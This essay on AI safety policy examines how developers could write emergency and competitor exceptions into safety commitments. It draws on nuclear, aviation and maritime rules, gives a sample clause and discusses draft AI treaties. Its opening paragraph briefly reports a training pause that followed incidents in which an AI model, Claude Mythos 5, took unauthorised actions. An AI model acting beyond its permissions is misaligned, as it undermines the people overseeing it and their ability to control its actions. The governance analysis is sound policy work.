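The policy permits the pause but doesn't require it, so Anthropic can end it without invoking an exception or amending anything. The company handled a pause the same way earlier in 2026, when it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old job. If Anthropic published similar criteria for the classifiers, such as the share of expert attacks they must block, outsiders could tell whether the release pause had ended for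 the reason Anthropic gave.

These pauses are evidence that a company can hold back without a binding promise. Anthropic accepted the delays while competitors were close, although its appendix requires a delay in that situation only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful. Investors didn't seem alarmed. The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long pause. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable". He writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, which is another condition that only Anthropic can judge.

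Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked in September whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei partly accepts the point in his proposals for legislation. He suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, determine when a pause in training is warranted. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own voluntary trial of the idea uses a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes.

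## How to write an exception into an AI safety commitment

The law lets operators of nuclear plants, aircraft and ships break strict safety rules in an emergency if doing so protects people. A competitor exception instead lets a developer reduce protection, so it needs much tighter conditions.

### Emergency rules for reactors, aircraft and ships

An American nuclear plant's licence sets out how the company must run it, including how long it may keep running with safety equipment out of service. Since 1983, the rule 10 CFR 50.54(x) has let the company depart from its licence without asking the regulator first when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety. The version for some newer licences, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, applies only if the action is reasonable and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is "immediately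 apparent". A suitably licensed operator must approve the action beforehand.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft guidance note, passes the decision to depart from a licensed operator to more senior managers if they are available. These managers need neither an operator's licence nor the operator's agreement. An industry template had been stricter, requiring the plant's emergency director to get a licensed operator's approval. The template is the better model for an AI company, where the most senior people often have the most to gain from a departure.

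Pilots have more freedom. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets a pilot break any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send a written report to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, only if the FAA asks for one. A pilot who departs from air traffic control's instructions must also tell the controllers as soon as possible, according to the FAA's manual for pilots, the *AIM* (2015).

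Rule 2 of the international collision regulations for ships (Irish Statute Book) lets a ship depart from the rules when special circumstances make this necessary to avoid immediate danger. But the regulations don't excuse a crew for neglecting a precaution that the circumstances called for, so a captain can be at fault for following the rules too rigidly or departing from them too readily. Departing is also dangerous because the other ship is relying on the rules. Bozzi (2024) explains in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* that under Rule 17, a ship that should hold its course may do otherwise only as a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision.

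A pilot who wrongly claims an emergency gains little and shares the danger with the passengers, so the law can let the pilot decide alone and have the decision reviewed afterward. A developer that drops a safeguard because of a rival usually has weeks to decide, and it may keep customers it would have lost while other people bear most of the risk.

Nuclear regulation has a second, stricter procedure that fits this situation better. When obeying the licence would force a plant to shut down without making anyone safer, the company can ask the regulator not to enforce the requirement for a short time. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), the problem must be temporary, unanticipated and not reasonably avoidable. The company must also take compensatory measures to ensure no net increase in risk.

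The regulator measures the added risk by multiplying the increase in the yearly chance of core damage by the time the exception lasts. Suppose a faulty pump raises the yearly chance from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. Running the plant for three more days then adds a 4/100,000 × 3/365 chance of core damage, or about 1 in 3 million, before any compensatory measures. AI developers can't yet calculate their risks this precisely, but they can apply the principle that a longer exception needs a stronger justification.

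### A sample clause

The sample clause below is for a developer that has promised not to release a potentially dangerous model until an outside laboratory has tested it and certain safeguards are in place. It has one procedure for emergencies and another for rivals' releases. Some parts adapt existing rules or proposals, including the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Others are inferences from how exceptions have worked elsewhere, and nobody has tested the combination. The numbers are illustrative.

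| Part | Sample wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency trigger | The company may depart from a requirement when it must do so immediately to protect people from serious harm, and no permitted action would protect them as well. | Adapted from the nuclear rule |
| Rival trigger | The company may relax a named safeguard if a rival's model on general release has the same dangerous capability without an equivalent safeguard. This departure, together with all earlier ones, must not meaningfully raise the total risk. | Adapted from OpenAI's 2025 framework; adding up departures is an inference |
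| Events of its own making | The company may not rely on an event that it caused, invited or could reasonably have avoided. | Contract law and nuclear enforcement |
| Evidence about rivals | Two laboratories, independent of the company and of each other, must have tested the rival's model. The rival must have had 14 days to respond. | Inference |
| Outside approval | Two of three outside reviewers must agree in writing. They have no stake in any AI developer, and the company cannot dismiss them or withhold their fees. | Principle from emergency constitutions and the EU's AI Act; the panel is an inference |
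| Vote | Five of the seven members of the safety committee must agree, including two of the three who own no equity. | Inference |
| Start | The duty safety officer may approve reversible emergency steps at once. They lapse after 72 hours unless the committee and the reviewers confirm them, and the officer may not use this power again for 90 days. A departure based on a rival begins 30 days after public notice. | Adapted from emergency constitutions; the limit to reversible steps is an inference |
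| Expiry | A departure ends after 30 days, or when the company releases a more capable model if that is sooner. The company may renew it twice, with one more committee vote each time. | Adapted from Ackerman's escalator; the link to new models is an inference |
| Cost | The company pays all revenue from the departure into a fund for independent testing. Nobody who voted for the departure receives a bonus linked to it. | Principle from Obstfeld; the details are an inference |
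| Public notice | Within 24 hours the company publishes what it is doing, why, who approved it and what will end it. | Adapted from Scher and colleagues |
| Core | No departure may include publishing the weights of a dangerous model, giving the public unprotected help with mass-casualty weapons, switching off a model's monitoring, or deceiving the reviewers. | Structure from human rights treaties; the list is an inference |
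| Amendments | A change that weakens a requirement or this clause needs the same approvals and takes effect after 90 days. It does not apply to models already in training. | Inference |

The emergency trigger covers only harm to people, so a lost contract never qualifies. The rival trigger requires a model to be on general release, so that outside laboratories can test it. Neither trigger covers the fear of losing a lead, which depends on a forecast nobody can check.

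The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, uses "risk creep" to mean the gradual rise in danger that can follow when developers measure only the danger each new model adds. The rival trigger limits risk creep by adding up all the departures so far, so a series of small increases counts as one large one.

The ban on relying on avoidable events is partly meant to encourage planning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells its staff that a plant should not simply plan to request discretion once something breaks. A developer that books its outside test too late makes much the same mistake.

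The clause requires two independent tests because a single test produces too many false alarms, as in the earlier example of two rivals watching each other. The rival also has a right to respond, and may point out a safeguard that the laboratories missed.

The clause requires both the committee and the reviewers to agree, because the committee knows the company's systems but has a stake in the result, and the reviewers know less but have no stake. Suppose the four committee members who own equity always vote yes, and the other three judge independently, each approving 30 percent of unjustified requests and 80 percent of justified ones. A rule requiring five of seven votes would approve 66 percent of unjustified requests. Also requiring at least two of the three members without equity to approve lowers this to 22 percent and blocks only 10 percent of justified requests.

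An emergency departure from the commitment starts immediately because people may die during a delay. Relaxing a safeguard because of a rival is rarely so urgent, and a 30-day wait gives critics time to find errors in the evidence. Both kinds of departure expire, so a company that wants a lasting change has to amend its policy openly.

The payment removes the direct profit from a departure without fining a company for helping in a real emergency. It probably undercharges for departures justified by rivals' actions, where the main gain may be customers who stay for years, so taking away bonuses matters more in those cases. The nuclear regulator discourages overuse in another way, by normally acting against any violation that led a plant to ask for discretion, even if it grants the request (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1993). An AI developer could likewise let the reviewers publish a finding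 about any mistake that made a departure necessary.

Publishing the conditions for ending a departure from the commitment makes it harder for the company to replace its original reason with a new one later. Employees and rivals can also contradict a false public notice more easily than a private decision.

Amending the policy must be slower than using the exception, or a company in a hurry will amend the policy instead. Changes that make the policy stricter can take effect immediately. A board could still repeal the rule on amendments unless that rule is in a document the board can't change alone, such as the company's charter, a contract with the testing laboratory, or a law.

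### Testing the clause on four cases

In the first case, a rival releases a model that answers every request and finds software flaws as well as the developer's model does, so the developer wants to remove its own filters. If the laboratories need two weeks for their tests, the process takes about two months, including the rival's 14 days to respond and the 30 days' notice. The reviewers then have to ask who would gain new help if the filters were removed. They might approve if nearly every would-be attacker already uses the rival's free model, but they should refuse if many know only the developer's model.

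This is a bad answer if the developer is much more careful than its rival and will lose its lead, along with its influence over how the technology develops. Someone who shares Scott Alexander's view of the race could reasonably reject the clause because it gives the developer no relief in that case. The developer can still train new models, but losing revenue to the rival would eventually slow its research too.

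The clause works well in the second case, the hypothetical attack on hospitals, in which an unreleased model is the best tool for repairing the software. The duty safety officer can give hospital security teams access through the company's own servers within an hour. The company can withdraw that access at any time, and the committee and reviewers have 72 hours to examine the evidence.

The exception works badly if the hospitals' networks are down and their engineers need a copy of the model on their own machines. The company couldn't be sure of getting every copy back, so the officer may not hand one over without the committee and the reviewers, and patients could die in the time it takes to reach these people. The company can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by keeping two reviewers on call.

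In the third case, a government orders the company to deploy a model before it has passed its tests. The sample clause doesn't mention such orders, which is a serious gap, since a company's policy can't override the law. Nuclear rules are a possible model. The Code of Federal Regulations allows departures from a reactor's licence in a national security emergency that Congress or the President has formally established. An AI developer's policy could similarly allow an exception only when the developer receives a binding written order, and only as far as the order requires. A request from an official, or a threat to cancel a contract, would not be enough.

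An exception for legal orders should apply only if the company did not lobby for the order, and the company should publish the order's existence as soon as the law allows. If a lawful order requires something the commitment's core forbids, such as switching off a model's monitoring, the company can challenge it in court. If it loses, it must break either the law or its promise, and no wording in a private policy can prevent that.

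In the fourth case, the outside laboratory has a three-month queue and can't run a required test before the planned release. The clause allows no exception, because the company can release the model later. Repeat tests of a model already in use are different. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's published specifications let a nuclear plant run a routine test late by up to a quarter of the normal interval, or about three weeks for a quarterly test. If the plant discovers that it has missed this deadline too, it must run the test within 24 hours or one full interval, whichever is longer. It must evaluate the risk if it takes more than 24 hours. If it still hasn't run the test by the end of that period, it must treat the safety condition as not met.

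A similar grace period would suit an AI model that passed its last test, and it would have covered the evaluations that Anthropic once finished three days late. A new model has never passed, so it should get no grace period. The clause works badly if the only qualified laboratory closes or the test becomes meaningless, because a safe model might then be delayed 90 days while the policy is amended. The policy could avoid this delay by letting the reviewers accept a substitute test that is at least as demanding.

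### The case for allowing no exception

Some acts could do so much harm that even a good review procedure is too risky. Suppose reviewers receive 100 requests for an exception. One is safe and would save 10,000 lives. Each of the other 99 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a billion people, an expected loss of a million lives. The exception does more good than harm only if the reviewers approve fewer than about one in 10,000 of the unjustified requests.

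Under an absolute rule, nobody has to decide how serious an emergency is, which has also helped judges enforce the ban on torture. Employees can recognise a violation without seeing secret evidence, and nobody gains by inventing an emergency.

However, the emergency may be as large as the risk. If granting the one justified request would save a billion lives, the exception would be worth having even if the reviewers approved every request. Anthropic's 2023 exception for an "extreme emergency" covered a similar case. An absolute rule could also fail in such a crisis, because people who believed they had to break it to prevent a catastrophe would probably do so, without the procedures an exception would have imposed.

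International law makes it hard to write a commitment with no exit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the view that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability, which implies a treaty that never ends. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause if all the parties consent or if the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. It may also be able to cite a fundamental change of circumstances, as Ukraine could over landmines. Finke thinks such a change could include an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI. If so, a treaty might contain an implied competitor exception even if its text includes no exceptions.

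Absolute rules suit acts that drafters can describe precisely, that nobody can undo, and that would rarely help in an emergency. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic meets all three conditions. It would rarely help in an emergency because a company can almost always give defenders controlled access instead. Building a model above some level of capability fits the conditions less well, because the level is hard to define and the two sides dispute whether crossing it could ever save people.

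### Exit terms in draft treaties and a template framework

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The institute is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction on the current path. The treaty has no end date, but a state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state itself judges whether this condition is met, and the condition resembles the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

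The difference is that, during the required 12 months' notice, the departing state must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Withdrawal therefore doesn't give a state the freedom it would most likely be leaving to gain, which discourages insincere claims far more than a notice period alone would.

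A state determined to build superintelligence has little reason to surrender its chips first. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and threatening either with military action could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

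The Protective Actions are an emergency exception too. As a last resort, a state may act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. At first, only the United States and China sit on the council, so a finding against either might be hard to obtain. Reviewing an action afterwards is also a weak safeguard when the exception allows an airstrike.

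The council can amend the treaty by consensus. While it has only two members, either can block an amendment that would weaken the treaty, but the two can also weaken it together without anyone else's agreement. This is why the sample clause requires approval from people with no stake.

Finke's proposal allows a much easier exit. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in training, and it would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about four months, so members should be able to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. Such outsiders are the main reason for the withdrawal clause, and Finke would not recommend including it if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

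Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless the parties accept conditions for relaxing it or agree to extend it by two years. This reverses the usual advice on sunsets, because the protection expires if the parties disagree. A deadline may persuade states to join, but a member that wants to race could wait and refuse an extension. Finke acknowledges that developers could use the time before the deadline to prepare for a faster start.

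METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a single company, based largely on the EU's Code of Practice, and METR does not present it as ideal. It lets the company develop, release or use a model only when the company deems the risk acceptable. Because the company judges its own risk, it will seldom need an exception to this rule, even though the rule sounds absolute.

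The template's security rule has a narrower and more easily checked exception. It requires strong protection against theft only for models whose "capabilities are not inferior to those of at least one" model that anyone can download. The apparent aim is to exempt models weaker than one already available, since a thief would gain little from them. But someone could read the rule as covering any model that matches even the weakest downloadable one, which would exempt almost nothing. "The company need not protect a model that is less capable than a freely downloadable one" would be clearer, though someone would still have to decide how to compare two models that are good at different things.

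### Problems specific to AI

An exception of a few weeks can matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic is trying, would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The model behind these estimates has wide uncertainty, but they show that the calendar length of a safeguard is a poor measure of its effect.

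The sample clause's 30-day limit would be useless for a 14-day waiting period, because the exception would last longer than the waiting period itself. A drafter should set the length of each exception as a share of the length of the requirement it suspends. It also helps to end exceptions when a more capable model appears, since evidence about the old model may no longer apply.

Secrecy makes public notice difficult. The company may be unable to describe a software flaw until engineers have repaired it, or to disclose an order that a government has classified. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a state delay its public statement until security permits, so the state might never make one. A fixed deadline is safer. The company could give the reviewers the full evidence immediately, announce the departure within a day, and publish the details within six months unless the reviewers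 agree to a further delay. The treaty also protects whistleblowers and cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them. The company could promise the same protections to employees who report that a trigger was false.

Qualified reviewers are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and many of the people who understand frontier models best own shares in one of these companies. Developers could pay into a common fund that supports a standing group of reviewers, who would serve long terms and be barred from joining a developer soon afterwards. Government testing institutes could supply some of the reviewers. The group will still face questions that the evidence can't settle. Lifland thinks contested judgments about blocking models are unavoidable given the current science, but still prefers that a government make them, because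 companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interest accurately.

Competition law can discourage developers from talking to one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American antitrust authorities might question collaboration that restricts output or shares sensitive information. An agreement to pause development could restrict output, and a detailed exchange about safeguards could reveal sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may stop companies from cooperating. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what they allow.

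The sample clause avoids some of this difficulty. The rival gives its answers to the independent laboratories instead of the developer, and the laboratories need to report only whether an equivalent safeguard exists. Each company can also adopt the clause on its own. But if several companies negotiated identical clauses and agreed when to use them, the legal risk could return, so developers would still need the guidance that Anthropic requested.
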